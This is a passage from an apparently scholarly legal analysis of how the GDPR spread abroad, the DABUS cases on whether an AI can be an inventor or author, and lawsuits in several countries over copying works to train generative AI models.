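When all five conditions hold, companies apply the EU rule worldwide, which Bradford calls the de facto effect. In the de jure effect, legislatures outside the EU adopt similar rules. The de facto effect can lead to the de jure effect, because a company that already pays to follow European rules at home may lobby for a statute that makes its domestic competitors do the same.

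Only the fifth condition is doubtful for personal data. In May 2018 Microsoft extended the main GDPR rights to its consumer customers worldwide. That same spring Facebook prepared to move the contracts of about 1.5 billion users in Africa, Asia, Australia and Latin America from its Irish company to its American one, which would put those users outside the GDPR. Both companies ran global services and faced the same law, so technical difficulty can't explain why they chose differently. Unlike Microsoft, Facebook earned most of its money from advertising based on personal data.

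Broader evidence is also mixed. Christian Peukert and colleagues followed more than 110,000 websites from a year before the GDPR took effect until six months after. The sites reduced their connections to outside technology companies, such as advertising and analytics services, even when the GDPR did not legally cover them. This is good evidence of spillover, though over a short period. Jens Frankenreiter compared the privacy policies of American online services and found that many promised European users more than they promised Americans. Rules seem to spill over most when a supplier changes a shared component for everyone, and least when a company can add a separate paragraph for Europeans to its policy.

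Legislatures have other reasons to copy European law. An adequacy decision is valuable to a country whose companies process European data, and Japan negotiated one that took effect in January 2019. To get it, Japan adopted supplementary rules that apply only to data from Europe, much as the United States later set up a complaints procedure for people in approved countries. Other governments wanted a tested text, or had joined the Council of Europe's data protection treaty, which is older than the EU's rules and open to countries outside Europe. A count of 172 laws therefore can't show how many of them exist because of the Brussels Effect.

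### Similar statutes, different enforcement

Critics of the theory reply that copying a statute is easier than enforcing it. Brazil's 2018 law follows the GDPR closely, and in September 2025 the Commission proposed to find Brazil's data protection adequate. But when the Brazilian authority imposed its first fine, in July 2023, it fined a small telecoms company 14,400 reais (about $3,000). Two months earlier, Ireland had fined Meta €1.2 billion. The comparison favors Europe, since the Brazilian authority was new and Brazilian law caps each fine at 50 million reais, but the difference still matters to a company deciding how much to spend on compliance.

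China's 2021 statute shows why it is hard to judge convergence by wording. It requires a legal basis for using data, gives people rights of access and deletion, and allows fines of up to 5 per cent of turnover. Chinese regulators do use it against companies, but no independent authority enforces it, and it does little to stop the state from collecting what it wants. The statute would very probably fail the test the CJEU applied in *Schrems II*, even though its text is much closer to European law than anything Congress has passed. The rules have converged while the outcomes remain far apart, the reverse of what happened with software patents in Europe.

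The critics are right about outcomes, but they don't refute the whole theory. Bradford's de facto effect depends on how the EU treats companies that sell to Europeans, and a weak regulator in another country doesn't change that.

### When the original changes

The EU has begun to relax the law that others copied. In September 2025, one day after *Latombe*, the Court of Justice held that coded data about people might not count as personal data for a recipient who has no realistic way to identify them. In November 2025 the Commission proposed adding a version of that view to the GDPR. The same proposal would confirm that companies may rely on their "legitimate interests" to train AI systems on personal data, let them refuse abusive requests for access, and require them to report only serious data breaches, within 96 hours instead of 72. The European Parliament and the member states have to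 approve such changes. The EU's data protection authorities urged them in February 2026 to reject the new definition of personal data.

None of this would change much for transfers to the United States. The *Schrems* judgments rest on the Charter, which the Commission cannot amend with a proposal to simplify the GDPR. noyb points out that changing the requirement of independent oversight would take a unanimous vote of the member states.

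Countries that copied the GDPR will keep their statutes as they are until their own legislatures act. If the EU adopts the proposal, a hospital in Nairobi or São Paulo could have duties that a hospital in Paris no longer has. These countries would not lose access to European data by remaining stricter, and they may keep it even if they loosen their laws. Britain relaxed parts of its version in June 2025, and the Commission renewed Britain's adequacy decision that December for six years.

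Judges would notice the change sooner than diplomats. A Kenyan or Brazilian court that wants to know what "personal data" means can now look to the EU Court of Justice, which interprets nearly the same words. Once the wording differs, newer European rulings will be less useful as persuasive authority, and lawyers will argue over whether laws modelled on the European one should follow its old interpretation or the new one.

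## AI as inventor and author, 2018–2026

Most of the disputes so far reached different courts with different parties and evidence, so it is hard to tell how much of the disagreement was about law. In 2018 Stephen Thaler, who develops AI systems in Missouri, began something closer to an experiment. He applied for patents on two inventions and told every patent office that their only inventor was DABUS, an AI system he had built and owned. The question was who the inventor was, not whether AI software can be patented.

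### One applicant, 18 jurisdictions

One invention is a food container with a fractal wall, whose pits and bulges let containers lock together and make them easier to grip. The other is a warning light that flickers about four times a second in a pattern meant to stand out from other lights. In September 2019 Thaler combined them in one international application, which an applicant can then pursue country by country, and he eventually sought protection in 18 jurisdictions. His main argument nearly everywhere was that whoever owns a machine owns what it produces, as a farmer who owns a cow owns its calves.

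The experiment is imperfect because some of the leading rulings, including the first British ones and the German one, came from separate applications for the same inventions. Hardly anyone checked whether DABUS had worked alone, and the UK Supreme Court pointed out that the patent office had just accepted Thaler's account. But assuming the same facts in each court helps in comparing the rulings, because any differences in the results must then come from something other than the facts.

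Thaler's supporters publish a list of the results in The Artificial Inventor Project's *Patent*, last updated in March 2026. It counts Germany and Switzerland as places that granted the application, although the courts there only sent it back for examination. (Germany did register a utility model, a lesser right that the office grants without checking novelty.) Judgments and official decisions give a less favourable picture, shown here with pending cases as they stood in March 2026:

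| Jurisdiction | Main decisions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Africa | Patent office, July 2021 | Patent naming DABUS |
| Taiwan | Intellectual Property and Commercial Court, 19 August 2021 | Refused |
| Australia | Federal Court, 30 July 2021; Full Court, 13 April 2022 | Accepted, then refused; High Court declined to hear the case on 11 November 2022 |
| United States | Federal Circuit, 5 August 2022 | Refused; Supreme Court declined to hear the case in April 2023 |
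| New Zealand | High Court, 17 March 2023 | Refused; appeal pending |
| United Kingdom | Supreme Court, 20 December 2023; High Court, 1 September 2025 | DABUS refused, then a form naming Thaler refused |
| South Korea | Seoul High Court, 16 May 2024 | Refused; appeal pending |
| Germany | Federal Court of Justice, 11 June 2024 | DABUS refused, Thaler accepted; back to the patent office |
| Japan | Intellectual Property High Court, 30 January 2025 | Refused |
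| Canada | Commissioner of Patents, 5 June 2025 | Refused; appeal pending |
| Switzerland | Federal Administrative Court, 26 June 2025 | DABUS refused, Thaler accepted; back to the patent office |
| European Patent Office | Boards of Appeal, 21 December 2021 and 5 February 2026 | DABUS refused, then forms naming Thaler refused |
| Brazil, China | Patent offices | Refused; appeals pending |
| Israel, Saudi Arabia | Patent offices | Refused; no further appeal |
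| India, Singapore | None yet | Awaiting examination |

South Africa's patent, widely reported as the first to name a machine as inventor, came from an office that does not examine whether an invention is new or obvious. IPKat's *No take-backs for Thaler on AI inventorship claim* (2025) says the office does not examine claims about inventorship in international applications either, and calls the significance of the grant "certainly overblown". The Artificial Inventor Project answers that the office does check formalities, and that naming an inventor is one of them. But checking that an applicant has named an inventor does not settle whether the law allows that inventor to be a machine, and nobody in South Africa gave reasons that a foreign judge could weigh.

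### Eight and a half months in Australia

The Australian ruling carried more weight because a judge gave reasons for it. On 30 July 2021 Justice Jonathan Beach of the Federal Court held that an AI system could be an inventor under the Patents Act. The Act does not define "inventor", and Beach thought the word could describe anything that invents, much as "dishwasher" can describe a machine. He reasoned that Thaler could own the patent because Thaler owned DABUS and controlled its output. The English High Court had ruled the opposite way in September 2020, so the two courts were now split over the same invention on the same assumed facts.

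Five judges of the Full Court unanimously reversed Beach on 13 April 2022, eight and a half months after the original ruling. They reasoned that the Act gives the right to a patent to the inventor or to someone who takes it from the inventor, and that this chain has to start with a person. HGM Legal's *Can AI be an inventor?* notes that Australia had until then been the only country where a court had accepted an AI as an inventor. The Full Court ended the split between countries by reinterpreting Australia's own statute, and no court has reopened it since.

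### Can the person who used the machine be the inventor?

Thaler could then name himself as the inventor instead. He had resisted this, partly because falsely claiming to be an inventor can be a crime in the United States. When he tried it, the results differed.

In Germany, Thaler proposed several wordings for naming the inventor, and the Federal Court of Justice ruled on each in *DABUS* (2024). It did not allow him to name DABUS as the inventor or to name no inventor. It also rejected a form that named Thaler while the description of the invention said that DABUS had created it, because a reader could not tell whether that sentence described a tool or contradicted the form. It accepted a form that named Thaler and added that he had prompted DABUS to generate the invention.

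The German judges thought that a human contribution is enough to make someone an inventor if it significantly influenced the overall success. They did not decide whether owning the system is enough, or whether the person must have trained it, started its search or selected the result. The Artificial Inventor Project reads the ruling as requiring only that a human cause the invention, but the court did not go that far. The court also did not find that Thaler was the inventor, which German examiners do not normally check.

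The Swiss Federal Administrative Court (Bundesverwaltungsgericht, 2025) decided that Thaler could be named as the inventor. He had supplied data and helped train DABUS. He had also received its output and passed it to his patent attorneys, from which the judges inferred that he had recognised an invention in it. Together these contributions were enough, though paying for the system would not have been. The judges found it understandable that most Swiss and German scholars regard the person who recognises an invention in the output as its inventor, since patent law has always protected discoveries made by accident. The court still charged Thaler five sixths of the costs because it had granted only his third-choice request.

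Stephen Thaler lost in Britain's Supreme Court in December 2023. Two days later he filed a form naming himself as the inventor, with an addendum stating that the AI system DABUS had conceived the invention and that he was "not an inventor under traditional criteria". In *Stephen Thaler v The Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks* (2025), the High Court judge called the claim that Thaler was the inventor "obviously defective", because his own addendum contradicted it. The judge did not decide what a person must contribute to count as an inventor. Thaler complained that he was being penalised for his honesty. He had a point, because the patent office's barrister had told the Supreme Court that a form simply naming Thaler would have met no objection.

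The EPO's Boards of Appeal also refused Thaler in *Designation of inventor/DABUS* (2026). His first form had much the same addendum as the British one. In a milder version, he wrote that he had "caused" DABUS to conceive the invention but that DABUS had identified what was new about it, which the board considered the core of an inventor's work. He then tried the exact German sentence that the Federal Court of Justice had accepted. The board refused that too, because the EPO's form is for applicants who are not the sole inventor, whereas the German form had also recorded that the inventor was the applicant. A last version, which gave only his name, might have worked, but he filed it weeks before the appeal hearing, after twice declining the examiners' invitation to submit a new request.

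### How much of this is a real split?

There is little disagreement about AI inventorship, at least between Germany, Britain and the EPO. The British addendum would probably have failed in Germany too, since it resembles the wording that the German court rejected. The EPO board described its view as "in line" with the German ruling and agreed that people can be the inventors of things they develop with AI. The sentence that the German court accepted did fail at the EPO, but the board's explanation is about a form, and the next applicant can avoid the problem by leaving the sentence out.

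A real disagreement is more likely between Switzerland and the United States. American law requires conception, meaning that a person formed a definite and permanent idea of the complete, working invention. Suppose a chemist trains a model on general data and leaves it running overnight with no particular target. In the morning she spots a promising compound in the output and sends it to her attorney. The Swiss ruling suggests that she is the inventor, but in the United States she might well not be, because the idea was complete before she saw it. Haug Partners' *Swiss Court Signals More Lenient Approach to AI Inventions* (2025) also suggests that Switzerland may have set a relatively low standard.

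No American court has ruled on such a case. In November 2025 the US patent office told examiners to treat AI as a tool, like laboratory equipment, but that guidance does not bind judges. *AI時代發明權歸屬陷挑戰 美專利局新指導法院不買單* (2026), an article in the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒, summarises an alert from the law firm Nixon Peabody. According to the firm, stating a desired result does not count as conception, and a patent owner who used a vague prompt would need to show creative selection or testing afterwards. The firm expects defendants in patent suits to argue that a machine did the inventing. It also warns that one claim without a human inventor could invalidate the whole patent, including claims people did invent. So the second question may be settled in suits over valuable products rather than in appeals by an applicant who says he invented nothing.

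### Authorship

Thaler ran a similar test in copyright. He asked the US Copyright Office to register a picture called *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*, naming another of his systems, the Creativity Machine, as its author. The office refused, and in March 2025 the D.C. Circuit upheld the refusal in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*. It held that the Copyright Act requires a human author because, among other things, the Act measures the length of copyright by the author's life and lets the author's family inherit certain rights. On 2 March 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case (Mills 2026, *Supreme Court Lets Stand Ruling That Bars AI Copyright*). The ruling therefore stands, but it is not national precedent.

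Chinese courts are often said to disagree about AI authorship. In November 2023 the Beijing Internet Court ruled for a man named Li, who had used the image generator Stable Diffusion to make a portrait of a young woman. A blogger had removed the watermark and used the picture to illustrate a poem. The court found that Li had made intellectual choices when he wrote the prompts, set the parameters and kept adjusting them until he liked the result. It awarded him 500 yuan (about $70).

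The Beijing Internet Court's decision in *Li v. Liu* is consistent with *Thaler v. Perlmutter*. The Beijing court also held that an AI model cannot be an author. Li said that the picture was his own work, while Thaler had told the Copyright Office that no human had made his. When Thaler later argued that he was the author himself, the D.C. Circuit held that he had raised the point too late.

The real disagreement is with the Copyright Office, which says that prompts alone do not give a person enough control over a picture. For the comic book *Zarya of the Dawn*, it registered the text and the arrangement a person had chosen, but not the AI-generated images. In 2023 it also refused to register a prize-winning picture whose maker, Jason Allen, reported using at least 624 prompts. Li probably could not have won under that approach. Still, the split is between an agency and mostly trial courts,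 which do not bind each other. In 2025 a court in Zhangjiagang, in eastern China, denied protection to AI-generated pictures of a butterfly-shaped chair because the designer could not document any creative choices.

India's copyright statute may lead it to a position close to China's. The Indian Copyright Office rejected an application naming DABUS as author but said that AI-generated work can have copyright, as Thyagarajan reports in *AI-generated work can get copyright but AI system cannot be author*. Under the Indian act, the author of a computer-generated work is the person who causes it to be created, so an Indian judge would not need to decide how creative a prompt is.

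### Why the first question was easy

Similar statutes are part of the explanation. Britain's act defines an inventor as the "actual deviser" of the invention, and New Zealand's uses the same words, according to Mondaq's *DABUS appeal denied in New Zealand*. Other statutes use different wording, but they too start patent rights with the inventor, who must therefore be able to hold them. European rules require the inventor's family name and place of residence. According to Chambers, the Japanese court noted that its statute uses a word for a person's name for inventors and a word that also fits companies for applicants. Australia's act left "inventor" undefined, which gave Beach room to disagree. Swiss law does not define the word either, but the Swiss judges joined the majority.

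Courts also often cited one another. The German judges listed rulings from Britain, Australia, the United States and New Zealand, and the EPO board's list in 2026 was longer. These citations probably made it more awkward for a court to be the exception. They are weaker evidence that any judge changed their mind, since the German court cited the foreign rulings as reaching the same conclusion and then argued from the German act. The British judge in 2025 found the American, German and Swiss materials "interesting" but noted that they came from different legislative schemes. The rulings are also not independent of one another, because one applicant made the same argument in all of the cases.

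I think the low stakes mattered at least as much. No industry depended on the answer, because a company that uses AI can nearly always name an employee as the inventor. Almost nobody except Thaler therefore lost a patent when courts ruled against DABUS, and judges could leave the policy to legislatures without much hardship. The Japanese court explicitly left it to the legislature, calling patents a tool of industrial policy rather than a natural right.

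That could change if applicants can no longer honestly name an employee as the inventor. The German court relied on the premise that no system searches for inventions without human preparation or influence, citing publications from 2019 to 2023. The Swiss judges said that current systems "(noch)", or "(still)", need a human contribution, and that it becomes harder to find one as systems grow more autonomous. If a drug company had a valuable compound but no employee who had done more than read the system's output, it would have far more reason than Thaler to appeal, and its competitors would have as much reason to oppose the appeal.

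## AI training and copyright: the split now open, 2023–2026

The courts' refusal to treat a machine as an inventor hurt hardly anyone except Stephen Thaler. Much more money depends on whether AI developers may copy books, songs and photographs without permission to train their models. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, count more than 100 pending lawsuits alleging copyright infringement by generative AI. Courts in San Francisco, Munich and London have already reached opposite results, though often because they were answering different questions.

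### Four questions in one dispute

Suppose a company in California downloads a German novel, trains a language model on it along with millions of other books, and offers the resulting chatbot in Germany. The novelist could complain about four things:

1. The company copied the novel onto its servers and ran it through the training program.
2. The trained model may have retained the novel. If so, the model itself may be a copy, and so may every duplicate of it.
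3. The chatbot may give users passages from the novel.
4. The copying for training happened in California, so a German court has to decide whether it can rule on that copying at all, and under which country's law.

The company can win on one of these points and lose on another. Headlines about a court allowing AI training usually refer only to the first point.

### What memorisation means

During training, a program has the model predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a passage, then adjusts the model's weights to make the correct token slightly more likely. Most of what the model learns is general, such as grammar. But if a passage appears many times in the training data, each of its tokens can become so likely after the preceding ones that the model reproduces the passage. Retaining training material in a form that someone can extract is called memorisation.

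The model gives the passage a high probability, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, but the file of weights does not contain the passage as a string of letters. If a model gives each correct token in a 50-token passage a probability of 0.99, it will reproduce the whole passage about 60 per cent of the time. At 0.9 it will do so about once in 200 attempts, and at 0.5 about once in a quadrillion. Courts have to decide how high the probability must be for the model to count as containing a copy.

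Lemley and Cooper think American courts will most likely hold, under current law, that a model contains a copy of a work only if the work is straightforward to extract. They find that result unsatisfying as policy. Lemley has represented Meta and Anthropic in the two San Francisco cases described below, though he had no clients as of July 2026.

On that test, a model can contain a copy of one book but not another. In 2025 Cooper and other researchers estimated that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 42 per cent of the first Harry Potter novel well enough to reproduce 50-token passages at least half the time. The figure for a novel by Richard Kadrey, who was suing Meta, was 0.13 per cent.

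Image generators can memorise too, but they seem to do it rarely. In 2023 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues took 350,000 of the most duplicated pictures in Stable Diffusion's training data, generated 500 images from each picture's caption, and recovered about a hundred near-identical copies.

### Two judges in San Francisco

Fair use is the American defence that permits some unlicensed copying. Judges weigh four statutory factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much the user took, and the effect on the market for the work. The defendant has a stronger case if the use is transformative, which roughly means that it serves a new purpose instead of replacing the original.

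Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had downloaded more than seven million books from pirate libraries. It had also bought printed books, cut off the bindings and scanned the pages. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, decided on 23 June 2025, Judge William Alsup held that training on the authors' books and scanning the purchased copies were both fair use. He assumed for the ruling that the trained models held compressed copies of the books. The authors did not allege that Claude had given users infringing text, and Alsup noted that the case would have been different if they had. But he did not extend fair use to the pirated copies that Anthropic had kept as a permanent library.

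The claims over those copies were due to go to trial. American law allows damages of up to $150,000 for each work that a defendant wilfully infringes, and about 480,000 works qualified, so Anthropic could in theory have owed more than $70 billion. In September 2025 it agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per work, and to destroy the pirated files. The agreement gave it no licence for future training, so Anthropic was paying for how it had obtained the books. No appeals court reviewed Alsup's view that training on them was lawful.

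Meta had also used pirate libraries, and 13 authors sued it in *Kadrey v. Meta*. Two days after *Bartz*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta, but mainly because the authors' lawyers had made the wrong arguments. He thought the authors' best argument was market dilution. A model trained on novels can help people produce so many competing novels that the originals sell less, even if none of the new ones copies a sentence. The authors had offered almost no evidence of this. They also could not show much copying in the outputs, since even an expert who tried could not get Llama to produce more than 50 words from any of their books.

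Chhabria thought training without permission would be illegal in many circumstances. Alsup had rejected the dilution argument, comparing it to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well leads to more competing books. Both developers won on training, but an author with good sales data could still win before a judge who follows Chhabria rather than Alsup.

### *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*

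The first American appeals court ruling on AI training concerned a much simpler product, a search engine for case law that Ross Intelligence was building. Ross asked Thomson Reuters for a licence to use its legal database, Westlaw, but was refused because it was a competitor. Ross then bought about 25,000 sets of legal questions and answers from a contractor, whose staff had based them on Westlaw's headnotes, short summaries of the points of law in a judgment.

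Judge Stephanos Bibas, an appeals judge sitting as a trial judge in Delaware, decided in 2023 that a jury should hear the fair use defence. In February 2025 he changed his mind and rejected the defence himself. He reasoned that Ross's use was commercial and not transformative, because Ross wanted to build a rival to Westlaw, and that it could harm both Westlaw's market and a potential market for training data. He found that the other two fair use factors favoured Ross.

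The Third Circuit affirmed his ruling on 29 September 2026. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) reports that Judge Montgomery-Reeves, writing for the panel, held that the headnotes are copyrightable. The group objects that the court misapplied the merger rule, which denies copyright to wording when an idea can be expressed in only a few ways. This objection applies far more to headnotes than to novels or songs.

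Ross's program answered a lawyer's typed question with passages from existing judgments and did not write any text itself. Law360's *3rd Circ. Calls Westlaw AI Fight 'Ordinary Copyright Case'* reports that the judges described the dispute as an "ordinary copyright case". Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* adds that the judges stressed that the case was not about generative AI, but that copyright lawyers expect the ruling's reasoning to be tested almost immediately in pending AI cases.

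The ruling binds federal trial courts only in Pennsylvania, New Jersey, Delaware and the US Virgin Islands, while most of the large suits against AI developers are in California and New York. Its reasoning should apply most easily to products that compete directly with their source, such as a news chatbot trained on one newspaper's archive, and less easily to a general chatbot trained on millions of books, which does not replace any particular book. *Ross* and *Bartz* therefore conflict less than their results suggest. The larger American disagreement is still between Alsup and Chhabria over dilution.

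### Munich and London

Two European judgments in November 2025, a week apart, looked like a direct clash over whether a model is a copy.

GEMA, which collects royalties for composers and lyricists in Germany, had sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs. Simple prompts made ChatGPT produce them largely word for word. On 11 November the Regional Court in Munich held that the model itself contained reproductions of the lyrics, even though it stored them only as probabilities.

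OpenAI relied on the EU's text and data mining exception, which lets commercial users copy works for automated analysis unless the rightholder has opted out. The judges accepted that the exception could cover copies made to prepare and analyse training data, but they did not think it covered lyrics that stay in the model afterwards, because keeping them is not analysis. They also held OpenAI, rather than the users who typed the prompts, responsible for the outputs.

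In London, the picture agency Getty Images had accused Stability AI of training Stable Diffusion on millions of its photographs. During the trial Getty dropped its claim about training, because it had no evidence that any training took place in Britain. It also dropped its copyright claim about outputs, since Stability had blocked the prompts that produced them. The remaining copyright dispute was mainly about imports. British law prohibits importing an "infringing copy" of a work, and people in Britain could download the model. On 4 November Justice Joanna Smith held that the model was not an infringing copy, because it did not store any of Getty's photographs and never had.

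Most of the apparent conflict between the two rulings comes from different evidence. The Munich judges had seen the model reproduce the lyrics, whereas Getty did not argue that the model's weights contained its pictures. An English judge might have found a copy given the Munich evidence, while a German judge could hardly have found one given Getty's. Neither court decided whether ordinary commercial training in Britain is lawful.

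Getty also raised a question that the Munich court did not have to answer. It argued that a model is an infringing copy if making it in Britain would have been an infringement, even if the finished model contains none of the works. Smith disagreed but allowed an appeal, which the Court of Appeal scheduled for November 2026. If that court accepts Getty's argument, English law will be stricter than the Munich ruling in one respect, because a developer could be liable for importing a model that has memorised nothing.

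### A German court applies American fair use

GEMA's next case was against Suno, an American company whose system generates songs from a short description. On 31 July 2026 the Munich court found that Suno had infringed copyright in six songs. A law firm's summary, quoted in The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026), lists four infringements: copying the songs for training in the United States, memorising them in the model in Germany, offering the model to the public, and producing the outputs.

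The finding about training is unusual because the copying took place abroad. Copyright is territorial, so a German court cannot apply German copyright law to copying in the United States. EU choice-of-law rules require it to apply the law of the country for which the claimant seeks protection, here American law, including fair use. The Freelance, a British journalists' union newsletter, reports that the judges first found that Germany's law on collecting societies allowed GEMA to sue in Germany, then spent 30 pages explaining fair use to readers trained in a different legal tradition.

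Suno lost on this point too. The judges found that it had scraped the songs from YouTube by getting around the site's download restrictions, so it had no lawful access to them, and that no other exception applied. The finding on access makes the ruling easier to reconcile with *Bartz*, where Alsup distinguished training on books from keeping a pirated library. It fits less well with *Kadrey*, where Meta won despite taking its books from pirate sites.

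American judges don't have to follow a Munich court's view of American law, and GEMA might struggle to enforce that part of the judgment in the United States, as the French groups would have struggled to enforce theirs against Yahoo. But a company that wants German customers cannot easily ignore a German court, even if it trains all its models in California.

In considering whether the model is a copy, the judges compared it to a JPEG or MP3 file, which discards some of the original data but still reproduces a recognisable picture or song. The Freelance considers this a direct contradiction of the Getty judgment. The comparison is a good answer to the argument that weights are only statistics, but it applies only to songs that someone can extract from the model. Getty had not argued that anyone could extract its photographs from Stable Diffusion.

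### Europe's route to a single answer

A Hamburg case shows how much the answer can depend on the stage at which copying happens. LAION, a German non-profit, compiles links to online images and their descriptions, which developers use for training. It downloaded a picture by the photographer Robert Kneschke to check that the description matched. In September 2024 the Regional Court dismissed his claim because the EU exception for scientific research covered the download. According to the law firm REVERA, the court did not decide whether the commercial exception would have applied.

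An appeals court in Hamburg upheld the result in December 2025 and found that the commercial exception also applied. The website's terms of use prohibited automated downloads, but the judges ruled that a ban written in ordinary prose was not a machine-readable opt-out by the standards of 2021, when LAION made the copy. The decision is compatible with the Munich rulings because LAION was only assembling a dataset, and nobody claimed that a model had retained Kneschke's picture.

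Germany's Federal Court of Justice could settle any differences between German courts, but only the CJEU can settle what the exception means for the whole EU. The CJEU's first generative AI case came from Hungary, where the publisher Like Company sued Google over answers from its chatbot Gemini. *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) describes the publisher's example, an article about a singer who wanted to bring freshwater dolphins to an aquarium at Lake Balaton. When asked to summarise the article, Gemini mentioned a 25-metre pool and critics' fears for the environment, neither of which was in the original.

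This is an awkward case for settling the law on training. Like Company does not claim copyright in the articles. It relies on a separate right that the EU gave press publishers in 2019, which covers only the online use of their publications. Gemini can also fetch web pages when a user asks a question (retrieval-augmented generation), so an answer about an article does not show that the article was in the training data. Wolters Kluwer's *Do AI models dream of dolphins in lake Balaton?* calls the connection between the training question and the facts "spurious at best".

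Maciej Szpunar, an Advocate General, took a similar view on 3 November 2026. An Advocate General is an independent adviser whose opinion the judges often follow but are not bound by. According to the CJEU's press release *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), he advised the court to declare the two questions about training inadmissible. Nothing showed that Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles, and he did not consider training an "online use" of a press publication.

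Szpunar discussed training anyway, and concluded that the text and data mining exception generally permits it. *EuGH-Gutachten* (Cornelißen, 2026) sets out two conditions. Developers must have lawful access, so they may not use obviously illegal sources such as pirate libraries or break technical protections. They must also respect machine-readable opt-outs. Szpunar accepted robots.txt, a file that lists the parts of a website automated programs should avoid, and thought even terms of use could be enough if current programs can reliably interpret them. The Hamburg judges' view of opt-outs may therefore not hold for copies made today.

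*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) starts from the premise that training involves reproduction, so developers need an exception. It treats the trained model separately from the copying before and during training. Szpunar warned that on these hypothetical matters he would "sometimes express a provisional view only" and might refine it in later cases.

His advice on outputs is meant to decide the case. The publisher's right protects only the way an article expresses facts, not the facts themselves. In his view, a chatbot's use of an article can infringe if the chatbot reaches the article unlawfully, for example by getting around a paywall, or if its answer reuses the article's wording so recognisably that the user no longer needs to read the original. The provider is responsible if such use is inherent in its business model or if the provider has not taken credible and effective measures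 against it. Rijo reports that the dolphin summary probably does not meet this test.

If the judges follow the advice, they will rule on outputs and leave open the questions about training and the trained model. Verfassungsblog (2025) had predicted that they could avoid deciding whether a model is a copy. Another national court would then have to refer the open questions. In the meantime, the Munich court's view of memorisation will remain influential, although it binds no other court.

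Szpunar's reading would also leave a split with *Bartz*. If the novelist's publisher sold the book as a download with a valid machine-readable opt-out, a company that trained on it in Germany would infringe, however it obtained its copy. Under Alsup's reasoning, a company could buy a copy and train on it in California without infringing, even if the author objected.

The EU has also tried to reach training abroad through its AI Act, which requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting opt-outs. The Act's preamble extends this duty to models trained outside the EU. A regulator may act against a provider that breaks the duty, but the Act does not give the novelist a copyright claim over copying in California.

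### China, India and Japan

Chinese courts have mostly ruled on outputs. In February 2024 the Guangzhou Internet Court held a website liable because its image generator produced pictures of Ultraman, a Japanese superhero. The court awarded 10,000 yuan (about $1,400) and told the site to block such pictures. It refused to order the removal of training data, because the site used another company's model and had not trained one itself.

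Later that year, courts in Hangzhou held a platform liable for helping its users infringe copyright. The users had uploaded Ultraman pictures to train small add-on models. But the trial court suggested that copying works to train generative AI could be lawful if the purpose is not to reproduce their original expression. This remark did not decide the case, but it is close to the Munich court's distinction between analysing a work and retaining it.

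In India, the news agency ANI sued OpenAI in November 2024. The issues before the Delhi High Court include whether OpenAI may store ANI's articles for training and use them in answers, and whether an Indian court can hear the case when OpenAI's servers are abroad. The court had decided none of them by the end of 2025. That December, a government committee proposed a compulsory licence that would let developers train on any lawfully accessed work in return for royalties. Authors would not be able to opt out, much as composers who let one maker use a song on piano rolls could not refuse it to others.

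Japan answered the first question by statute. Since 2019, Article 30-4 of its Copyright Act has let anyone use a work for purposes such as data analysis, as long as the purpose is not to enjoy what the work expresses and the use does not unreasonably harm the copyright owner. The article has no European-style opt-out. In August 2025, three Japanese newspapers sued Perplexity, an AI search company, over answers based on their articles. By the end of that year, no leading Japanese ruling had decided how Article 30-4 applies to AI training.

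### Where the four questions stand

| Jurisdiction | Copying to train | Model as a copy | Outputs | Training abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Fair use in *Bartz* and *Kadrey*, for different reasons; not in *Ross*, which was not about generative AI | Alsup assumed it without deciding | Not decided in these cases | Not decided in these cases |
| Germany | Lawful for LAION's dataset | Yes, if the model has memorised the work | Provider liable in both GEMA cases | Suno liable under American law |
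| United Kingdom | Undecided, because Getty dropped the claim | No, if the model stores no works; under appeal | Undecided, because Getty dropped the claim | Importing the model did not infringe; under appeal |
| EU (CJEU) | Adviser: generally lawful, subject to opt-outs | No ruling | Adviser: depends on access and wording | No ruling |
| China | Hangzhou court suggested it can be lawful | No leading ruling | Platforms liable | No leading ruling |
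| India | Undecided at the end of 2025 | Not among ANI's main issues | Undecided at the end of 2025 | Jurisdiction undecided at the end of 2025 |
| Japan | Statute generally permits it | No leading ruling | Newspaper suits filed in 2025 | No leading ruling |

Courts seem closest to agreement on outputs. The judges in Munich and Guangzhou and the Advocate General in Luxembourg all thought that a provider can be responsible for outputs that reproduce protected expression, and Alsup left room for such a claim. This supports Biga's (2026) argument in *The Battle for Data*, a policy brief funded by Meta, that copyright still protects creators at the output stage when the law doesn't restrict training, so restricting training may not be the most effective way to protect them. That protection helps a songwriter whose lyrics are reproduced word for word, but it does little for a novelist who loses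 sales to thousands of new books that copy nothing, which is the harm that worried Chhabria.

Alsup, Szpunar and the Munich judges also agreed in objecting to unlawfully obtained copies, although they reasoned from different rules. *Kadrey* is the main exception, since Meta won the ruling on training despite having used pirate libraries. A developer that buys its books, respects opt-outs and prevents its model from reproducing long passages would reduce its risk in all three places.

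### Are licences making outcomes converge first?

Many developers are paying for material while the courts are still deciding whether they have to. OpenAI signed agreements with the Associated Press and the German publisher Axel Springer in 2023. Its 2024 deal with News Corp was reportedly worth more than $250 million over five years. In music, Universal settled with Suno's competitor Udio in October 2025, and Warner settled with Suno the following month. Both labels announced licensed products as part of the deal. In 2024, GEMA proposed a licence that would give its members 30 per cent of a provider's net income.

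Outcomes appear to be converging for the owners of large catalogues. News Corp is paid under its licensing deal whether American judges eventually follow Alsup or Chhabria. Such deals leave the legal split in place but make a final ruling less urgent for the largest companies on both sides.

Developers would probably pay some of this money even if no country required permission for training, because they are also buying new articles as they appear, well-organised archives and the right to display extracts. A list of deals therefore overstates how far companies have accepted that they need permission to train. The price of permission still depends on the law, since a publisher that might lose in court has less bargaining power.

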